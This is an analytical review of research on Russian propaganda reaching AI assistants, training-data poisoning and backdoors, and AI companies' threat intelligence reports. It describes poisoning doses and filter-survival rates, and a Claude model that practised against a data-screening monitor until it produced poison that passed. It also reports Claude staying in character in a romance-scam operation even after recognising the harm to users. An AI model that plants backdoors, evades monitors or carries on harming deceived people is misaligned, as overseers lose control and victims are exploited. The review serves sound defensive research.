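The 18% doesn't contradict either of the other figures, because an answer can cite RT in order to report what Moscow says. Assistants cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An assistant that supplies the evidence a user demanded may be serving that user badly, but nobody has necessarily manipulated it.

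The gap between 33.5% and 5% is harder to explain. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including all four brands from the later study. For the choice of chatbots to explain the gap, those four would have had to repeat false claims 5% of the time and the other six in more than half of their answers. Differences in how answers were coded could also explain it. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunked stories, which makes that less likely, but outsiders can't check because NewsGuard didn't publish its coding scheme or its full set of prompts.

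Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between the two figures. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the network had pushed, and critics say it worded its questions to get past safety filters. In the later study, three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and every question asked for a plain yes or no. Neither study sampled the questions people really ask, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would encounter this material.

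The 5% average comes from 21 answers that supported false claims. Gemini gave 14 of them but never cited a Pravda site, so most of the false answers can't be traced to Pravda through citations. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers, usually without endorsing the claim. Gemini may have picked up the claims from training or other websites, or it may have guessed wrong. The researchers think the chatbots probably didn't invent the claims, because several supported the same ones, but that argument is weak when the question already contains the claim and the chatbot only has to say yes.

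Counting links to Pravda can also miss its influence. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources. An assistant could therefore pick up a Pravda claim from Wikipedia without citing Pravda. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A list of banned Russian domains would not catch that citation.

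All these audits date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, and both ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false. That is a good sign, but two questions are too few to show whether the problem has gone away.

### Manipulation and data voids

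Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, topics on which reliable sources are so scarce that unreliable ones dominate search results. All 34 citations of Pravda came from questions based on NewsGuard's stories or on obscure claims, such as one about Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in the 96 answers about well-known claims. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

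That inference only rules out a very powerful kind of grooming. A propagandist who can't outrank Reuters on a famous story can still succeed on a story Reuters has never covered, and the citations would then cluster on obscure claims, as they did. The propagandist can also create the data void. No newspaper has any reason to deny a story about secret laboratories before someone invents it, so for a while the inventor's pages are the only ones on the subject. An answer can therefore reflect both a data void and manipulation, because a shortage of sources doesn't rule out that someone created or exploited it.

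The researchers accept that an operator could target or create voids, but doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the topic. This is reasonable evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles on everything will fill many voids without targeting them. Their data support the more modest conclusion that Pravda pages mostly surface when someone asks about an obscure claim, which makes the problem smaller than the 33% figure suggests.

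An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the reliable pages and the planted pages independently. Researchers would invent 200 harmless topics, such as the opening date of a fictional museum, and randomly assign 50 to each of four conditions: reliable pages only, planted pages with a wrong date only, both, or neither. They would connect the assistants to a private search index to keep the planted pages off the public web. Suppose the assistants gave the planted date for 60% of topics with only planted pages, 5% of topics with both, and almost none of the rest. This would show that planting caused the wrong answers, and that it worked mainly when reliable pages were missing. If the rate stayed near 60% when both were present, filling voids with reliable pages would offer little protection.

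A second experiment could use real claims. Researchers could collect 100 obscure stories from the Pravda network, ask a news organisation to publish fact-checks of a random half, and compare the assistants' answers before and after. This would show how much reliable coverage helps on the open web, where search engines decide which pages an assistant sees. To establish what the network's operators intended, investigators would need evidence that neither experiment provides, such as internal instructions, or publication records showing that the operators favoured topics with little reliable coverage.

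## Measuring whether poisoned data reaches and changes a model

Assistants that cite Pravda pages have usually found them through a web search, and a developer can stop that by blocking the sites. Blocking would come too late if the model had already been trained on those pages.

Reports about poisoned training data often merge four claims:

1. The poisoned material is on the web.
2. It is in a web archive, such as Common Crawl.
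3. It is in a finished training set.
4. It changed how a model behaves.

Each claim about a poisoned page needs its own evidence. Anyone with a link can confirm that the page is online. The archive's index and stored copy confirm that the archive captured it. Confirming that the page is in a model's training set requires searching the set itself. Confirming that it changed the model requires a comparison with a model trained on the same data without the poison.

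### From a web page to a training set

A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. Common Crawl releases about two billion pages a month. It stores the raw code a website sends and does not run the scripts that many sites use to fill in their content.

A second program then extracts the text, leaving out menus, buttons and other clutter. Next, simple rules filter out pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language detector discards pages in unwanted languages, a classifier scores the quality of the rest, and another program removes duplicates.

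In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through three public filtering systems. The most lenient kept 15.3% of them and the strictest kept 0.2%, partly because only 28% of the pages were in English.

### Estimating the chance of inclusion

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the inclusion probability for comments that a stranger leaves under other people's articles. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment has got through the step before:

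P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real sites, they then worked on saved copies, replacing the existing comments with their own texts of about 38 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Finally, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a public training set. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the English check, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. The product is:

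0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the finished set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) drawn at random from the archive. Only about 6,300 of those would have a comment section.

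The real chance of inclusion could be well below 0.13%. The first factor includes all pages with comment software, even those where strangers can't post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 23% had forms that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived filtering as often as the rest, the probability would fall to 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would raise the number of attempts further. Every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl, so the estimate also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears.

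Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). This comparison overstates the threat. To reach 0.13%, someone would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, and each comment would add a few dozen words, whereas Wikipedia contributes entire articles.

HALFLIFE is most useful when one factor turns out to be close to zero. Anyone can buy online advertising to put text on other people's websites, but the second factor is about zero for advertising, so it makes no difference how many pages carry it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the site loads the advertisement only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The team also reloaded 10,000 pages in a program that runs scripts.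 Most of the advertisements then appeared in separate frames, whose content the surrounding page cannot read. A few slots contained text, but it was leftover code or Google's automatic suggestions, never an advertiser's message.

### Where the number 250 comes from

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make attacks harder as training sets grew. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

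Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more clean text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

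This is strong evidence against thinking about backdoors in terms of the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The same pattern appeared when the poisoned data was added in the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant.

Planting a backdoor with 250 documents does not show that the same number can change what a model states as fact. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the poisoned documents are nearly all the training data on it, whereas a claim about a war or a vaccine competes with everything else in the training set on that subject. A backdoor also stays hidden until someone enters the phrase, but a change in what the model states as fact would have to show up in its answers to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues describe the backdoors they tested as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

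The researchers also did not put the poisoned models through the full training that a commercial assistant receives. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor in an existing model that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is uncertain because it combines the number of documents from one study with the inclusion probability from the other. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. These experiments don't show whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more.

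The two studies also tested different kinds of poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Gibberish, the kind of poison that worked with 250 documents, would therefore rarely survive rewriting. No one has shown that 250 documents are enough for brand claims, which survive far more often.

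### Shifting a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to a belief. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring the first brand. They trained models on 40 of these, repeated as often as the dose required, and kept the other 20 for testing. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%.

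The researchers scored each model twice, before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning data contained no poison. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
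|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly worked, even on questions the models had never seen. After tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift from the higher dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

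It is hard to tell whether any effect remains in the largest models. A shift of 2.6 points is fewer than two questions out of 60. All the shifts in the table for the two largest models are positive, which suggests a small lasting effect, but the shifts for each size are measured against the same clean model. If that model happened to score low, they would all look too large. In another version of the experiment, the poison had no labels marking the question and answer, so it looked more like an ordinary comment. At the higher dose, it shifted the two largest models' scores by +0.1 and −0.3 points after tuning.

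Equal percentages in the table mean very different amounts of poison, because the larger models were trained on more text. For the largest model, even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. That is about 40 times the 250 comments in the attack estimate, and it moved the score by 2.3 points after tuning.

However, two models trained on similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts before tuning. The 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. The first shifted by 9.5 points and the second by 11.1, although the second was trained on 11 times as much clean text. So Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its share seems to hold for preferences too, at least until the model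 is tuned.

These results can't be extended with any confidence to commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger and are tuned for much longer. The trend in the table suggests that tuning would remove most of a weak preference. However, Graf and colleagues used only one tuning recipe and three pairs of brands, and their score measures probabilities. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to one answer without ever recommending Boeing to a user.

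### Looking for propaganda in real archives and models

All of that poison was simulated. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab (DFRLab) looked for real propaganda. Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. A share that small could still matter, since the backdoor experiments succeeded with a smaller one. But the count shows only that Pravda is in a web archive.

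DFRLab tested whether a model had memorised a known article by giving it the first sentence and letting it continue. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word has almost certainly seen the text in training, because it is very unlikely to produce so many words in the right order by chance. DFRLab chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that had not been tuned into an assistant, because tuning makes memorised text harder to find. It could not test Pravda's articles because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of them.

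They tested a January 2023 article by the broadcaster RT that repeated a Kremlin falsehood about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost verbatim. This is good evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, though the model may have learned it from a copy on another site. It is much weaker evidence about the model's behaviour, because a model that can reproduce the article might still call the story false when a user asks about it.

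The researchers got the opposite result for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages during 2023, but the model reproduced none of the content they tested. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data, but the test cannot show that Meta filtered these pages out. Models rarely reproduce a text that appeared only once or twice in their training data, so the pages could have been in the training set without this test detecting them. They could even have influenced the model, since the small models trained on brand comparisons changed their preferences on questions that were not in their training data.

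The audit also covered Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that place state media content on websites made to look independent. Common Crawl had stored many of these sites' pages as empty shells, for the same reason that it misses advertisements. The model did reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that also appeared on Glassbridge sites. Press releases go to many outlets, so this doesn't show that the model learned it from Glassbridge.

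A memorisation test would be more informative with a comparison group. Researchers could pick 200 archived articles at random, add 200 published after the model's cut-off date, and count how many in each group the model continues word for word. The later articles would show how often the model can match the text through stock phrases or lucky guesses. DFRLab reports results for one RT article, chosen because its claim was popular, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such articles a model has memorised.

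DFRLab acknowledges several of these limits but still draws conclusions that its data cannot support, including that training data "has already been compromised". For Pravda, it found pages in an archive but had no training set to search. The RT article does show that propaganda gets into training data, but that is to be expected for a large broadcaster's website, and nothing suggests that anyone put the article there to influence a model.

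It also predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. But it found no trace of 10,000 pages from a similar operation, which is a reason to be less certain. Testing the prediction would require comparing models trained with and without the Pravda pages.

DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as proof that so few documents can compromise a large model's answers, and says that only complete retraining can repair the damage. But the models in that experiment produced normal text unless the input contained the trigger phrase, and further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. The audit does support warning developers who train on recent Common Crawl data that they will probably encounter Pravda pages and should check for them.

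### One page in a finished training set

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, tracked material from opponents of AI who want to disrupt its training. Some website owners send AI crawlers into a "tarpit", an endless maze of generated pages that wastes the crawlers' time. Others redirect crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code containing deliberate errors.

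The team used Reddit discussions to identify eight public addresses that served such material. It then downloaded every copy in Common Crawl and checked the content, because an archive can list an address without having stored any of the generated text. Common Crawl had stored generated text from only three of the eight, totaling 564 distinct documents between January and June 2026. Of these, 550 came from two tarpits and contained meaningless filler, and the other 14 came from Poison Fountain.

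The researchers then searched FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. Only one of the tarpits, Nepenthes, was in the archive early enough to be included. The two crawls they searched contained 36 of its pages, and one of these was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls. Its timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second, so it almost certainly came from that copy.

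One page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model, but the finding matters because it confirms the third claim for material deployed in the real world, which Graf and colleagues could only simulate. It also gives a rough check on their estimate. One page in 36 is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 0.1% to about 15%. In HALFLIFE, a comment on a page already in the archive has a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering (0.719 × 0.055). The two figures are consistent, but one page is little evidence, and the material and filters were different.

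Zhang and colleagues also tested how well filters remove the output of Poison Fountain. Three members of the team read 164 samples of its code and found faults in 66.5%, such as broken logic or misused functions. They then ran about 1,000 samples through the filters used for StarCoder2, a training set of computer code. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were faulty, so the filters had removed hardly any of the errors. The filters check whether a file looks like code but not whether it does what it should.

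The 93.6% is only the last factor in the probability that the faulty code ends up in training data. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there. For Poison Fountain's text, the survival rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across the three web-page filtering systems. HALFLIFE's 0.13% depends on a single filtering system, so another developer's figure could be many times higher or lower. The team did not train any models on the material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

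### Why screening documents one at a time can miss the harm

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that developers would gain less than one might expect from having a capable model read every document and remove anything false or malicious.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen training data. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, since a real attacker would not normally have the monitor to practise on and would also face Anthropic's other defences. The experiment shows that data can pass a monitor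 and still do harm, but it does not measure how often this happens outside a laboratory.

In that study, the monitor failed to detect harm that was in the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data can have almost no effect until someone adds clean data.

In their simplest demonstration, the researchers took 500 pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, put a small white patch in the corner of each, and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small image classifier on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. They then repeated the training with 9,000 extra pictures of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. This time the classifier mistook 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for a 7.

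Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears together with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier can't tell from those pictures alone which of the two goes with the label 7. The clean pictures show that the digits don't, so the classifier links the label to the patch. They found the same pattern in two small language models, including a case where the hidden behaviour was giving misaligned answers. They tested only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, so nobody knows whether this also happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

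If the effect of poisoned documents depends on the clean data around them, counting them is a poor guide to the danger. HALFLIFE estimates how many get through, and the backdoor experiments suggest how many are enough, but both assume the clean data makes no difference. That was roughly true for the gibberish backdoor. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, however, the same poison could be nearly harmless in one training set and effective in another. An inspector who tested the poisoned part separately would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

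### What outsiders cannot check

None of these studies established all four claims for a single piece of real-world poisoned data. The Pravda articles are in an archive, and a Nepenthes page is in a training set, but neither has been linked to a change in a model. The brand comparisons did change models, but the researchers planted them themselves.

The main obstacle is that companies keep their training data secret. Zhang and colleagues note that companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. Outsiders use Common Crawl instead, but a company's own crawler may visit different sites or visit them more often. The company's filters are also secret, and among public filters, the choice of filter changed the survival rate of the same text several hundredfold. An outsider calculating an inclusion probability for a commercial model would have to guess every factor after the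 first.

It is no easier to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on poisoned data. Companies rarely release large models in the untuned form that memorisation tests need. If a finished assistant repeats a Pravda story with web search turned off, it may have learned the story from a site that copied it, or it may have agreed with a leading question. If the assistant rejects the story, the poisoned data may still have been in its training set, and tuning may have hidden the effect.

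Unlike outsiders, a developer can search its own training data for known Pravda addresses, as the developers of TildeOpen did when they filtered the network out. It could publish the number of matches without releasing the data, which would settle the third claim for its own model. It can also train two small models, one with the matching pages and one without, and compare their answers. This comparison would give only a first indication about the fourth claim.

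## What threat intelligence reports show about real attackers

Several AI companies now publish threat intelligence reports about criminals and spies they have found among their users. Investigators compile these reports from user records, technical traces and outside tips. Unlike trials with volunteers, the reports describe people who were trying to do harm. Their main weakness is that investigators know only about the attackers they caught and publish only some of those cases.

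### How investigators build a case

According to Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect and investigate suspicious activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they have learned.

A phishing case in OpenAI's October 2025 report shows most of these steps. Users writing in Chinese used a group of ChatGPT accounts to draft polite emails from academic and conference personas and to debug malicious software. An honest user could have made many of the same requests, so OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. The activity overlapped with public reports by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity about groups they were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages,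 which is much stronger evidence of a link to a campaign than similar wording would be.

OpenAI had to rely more on inference to work out who employed these people. They were targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and OpenAI considered this consistent with work for Chinese intelligence. It was more cautious about some Korean-language accounts in the same report. Their activity fitted what security researchers know of North Korean groups, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the accounts to them.

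Investigators often state their confidence in words. In its September 2026 review, Anthropic had medium confidence that a government contractor, not a state body, was running a Chinese operation to monitor dissidents, and high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor. These labels express how far the investigators trust their evidence, but nobody has measured how often a "medium confidence" judgement is wrong.

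Many cases begin with a tip from outside the AI company, so what a company finds depends partly on who else is investigating. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted the company to investigate a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

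A ban doesn't always end the activity. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

### What each investigator can see

An AI company can see a user's requests and the model's answers, sometimes before an attack begins, but it can't see what the user does with the material elsewhere. An email or security firm has the delivered messages, the malicious files and sometimes access to data from the victim's network, but it usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the messages or files.

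Google has records of both model use and attacks, because it runs the Gemini models and investigates attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Few published cases connect a model's use to an attack so directly. Google had not found any of the material made with Gemini for influence operations in circulation.

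Some researchers have the attackers' own records. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence group, published a study of logs from AI coding tools, including attackers' prompts. The attackers had exposed the material online through their own security mistakes, Nick Biasini of Talos said, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Researchers can use such records to follow an attacker from one model to the next. A Spanish-speaking attacker trying to break into cryptocurrency apps met resistance from a model with safeguards and moved to an uncensored one, which did the work. The company behind the first model would have had a record of the refusal but not of what the attacker did afterward.

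| Investigator | Has | Usually lacks | Finds most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, answers and account details on its own service | Events elsewhere, and work done on other models | Users whose requests set off a detector, or whom a partner reports |
| Email or security firm | Delivered messages, malicious files, traces in victims' networks | Prompts | Attacks on its own customers |
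| Researchers with attackers' records | Prompts to several models, with the tools and stolen files that resulted | Any record of attackers who secured their servers | Careless attackers |

The Talos sample also leans towards customers of commercial tools. The study mentions logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and someone running a private model with other software might leave no comparable logs.

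### Anthropic's September 2026 review

Anthropic's review of December 2025 to August 2026 covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic says the cases are not typical. They show what some attackers managed to do, but not how common such misuse is.

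The fraud case is an example of harm that no single conversation reveals. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, though about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas, running on Claude, exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited supply of messages and paid for more. The studio also recruited real people to reassure suspicious users on video calls, which a chatbot couldn't make.

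The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had disclosed a serious illness, but carried on. Anthropic doesn't say how many people paid or how much they lost.

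In its section on cyber operations, Anthropic tries to measure uplift, which it defines as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. For speed, it reports that one attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. For scale, it reports that a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Depth is the vaguest of the three, and seems to mean how much of a victim's systems an attacker can reach and understand.

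None of this has a control group, so the comparison is with what Anthropic's investigators think such people could have done before.

Sometimes that judgement is easy to accept. The dating personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 169,000 a day. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers to match that. But the right baseline for Claude may be another company's model, since the studio already used other models for suggested replies and pictures. AI as a whole may have added a great deal to this fraud while Claude added little beyond what another chatbot could have supplied.

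### A year of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They applied one method to every account, so their study is better suited to showing trends, which a selection of notable cases can't do. They summarized what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations, and the typical account used 16 different techniques. About 69% of the accounts sought help developing tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

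Each account's risk score adds up three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add the parts, rather than multiply them as in a traditional risk calculation, so that a user who had built working malware but not yet released it would still stand out. Suppose the parts had equal weight, and an account scored 90 out of 100 on the first two and 0 on impact because nobody knew of a victim. Averaging the parts gives 60, while multiplying them gives zero. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but a rising score isn't evidence of more successful attacks, and the researchers say the scores do not predict success.

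The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half had about the same number of accounts, chance could explain only about seven of those 23 percentage points.

In the same data, phishing fell by 8.6%, though Guru and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percent or percentage points. Tool development fell by 12%, and searching a victim's system for user accounts rose by 8.9%. Criminals may still be interested in AI-written phishing. Almost any model can write the emails, so phishers have little reason to use a closely watched service, and those who do are hard to spot.

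The data from Guru and colleagues also can't establish their conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned, and the share of risky accounts can grow even while the total stays flat or falls.

### What selection does to the numbers

The number of cases that a company publishes is the product of four factors:

published cases = real cases × share using this provider × chance of detection × chance of publication

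Suppose attackers run 10,000 campaigns with AI in a year, and 20% of those campaigns use one company's model. If the company detects 5% of the campaigns on its model and publishes a tenth of what it detects, it will publish 10 cases (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1). If better detectors raise the 5% to 10% the next year, it will publish 20, although the attackers have changed nothing. Even if the number of campaigns fell by a quarter that year, the company would publish 15, and a newspaper could mistake this for a 50% rise in AI crime.

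The last factor can change just as easily. OpenAI's October 2025 report contained seven case studies, while its reports of June, July and October 2026 each covered one or two operations. Someone counting reports would see a surge caused by the new format.

A share is sturdier than a count. If Anthropic had become twice as good at catching every kind of malicious account, the share of risky ones would have stayed the same. Detection can change the share only if it improves more for risky accounts than for the rest. How much more can be calculated from the odds, meaning the number of riskier accounts for each lower-risk one:

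- First half: 33 / 67 = 0.49
- Second half: 56 / 44 = 1.27
- Ratio: 1.27 / 0.49 = 2.6

A change in detection could explain the whole rise only if risky accounts became about 2.6 times as detectable relative to the others (2.5 times with the unrounded shares, 33.5% and 56.1%). For example, if there were 1,000 malicious accounts in each half of the year, 330 of them risky, and Anthropic caught 20% of both kinds in the first half, it would have caught 66 risky accounts and 134 others, making the risky share 33%. For that share to reach 56% in the second half, Anthropic would have to catch 52% of the risky accounts and still catch only 20% of the others.

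That is a big change for six months, and it would be impossible if Anthropic had already been catching more than about 38% of the risky accounts, unless it got worse at catching the others.

However, "detectable" here covers two steps, because the study included an account only if Anthropic caught it and then had enough detail to classify it. If riskier accounts became 60% more likely, relative to the others, to pass each step, the two increases would multiply to a factor of about 2.6. This is plausible because four in five of the accounts used Claude Code, an agent that carries out work on a computer, and such sessions probably leave a fuller record than a chat does. If attackers took up agents during the year, their later activity would have been easier to document.

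The scoring could also have changed over time. Guru and colleagues score accounts partly with Anthropic's safety classifiers, which the company keeps revising. The study doesn't report the spread of scores, but if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding six points to every account would produce the entire rise.

Preparatory work such as building tools was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts, and so was spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person). If Anthropic had merely caught more of the risky accounts, the rates of tool development and phishing should have barely changed, but both fell. This suggests that users were asking for different things, though a detector tuned to activity inside victims' networks could produce the same pattern.

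Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain a good part of it. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If risky accounts became 1.5 times easier to detect relative to other accounts, the true share would have risen from 33% to about 46%, a little over half of the published increase. The study is strong evidence that Anthropic's caseload became riskier, but only moderate evidence that attackers overall became riskier.

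### Whether other reports confirm the trend

Guru and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they supplied Verizon with 11 of the 12 months of their data, so Verizon's annual breach report doesn't independently confirm their findings on attackers' use of AI. Where the two publications agree about what attackers ask a model to do, they are describing the same accounts.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. This made flaws the most common starting point, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon credits AI with cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. That may be right, but counts of how breaches began don't measure whether the attackers used AI.

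Talos's evidence is independent of Anthropic's and more mixed. It includes attackers who got little out of AI, whom a company looking for notable cases would probably leave out. One operator had a list of 9,180 internet addresses and used AI-built tools to steal passwords and code. The recovered files contained material from 54 of those addresses, or 0.6%. Another had AI build a platform that sent mass emails to find which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. AI did nearly all the engineering, but much of that work was repairing faults it had introduced. The logs also contain drafts of a manipulative marketing campaign, but Talos found no confirmation that anyone sent them.

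Talos was similarly careful about a Turkish-speaking operator who had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. AI tools were in use across the operator's servers, but the recovered conversations did not link them to the mining software. An investigator with less complete records might have counted the mining operation as an AI-enabled attack.

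Talos and Anthropic disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, while Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices could produce malicious tools that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them much.

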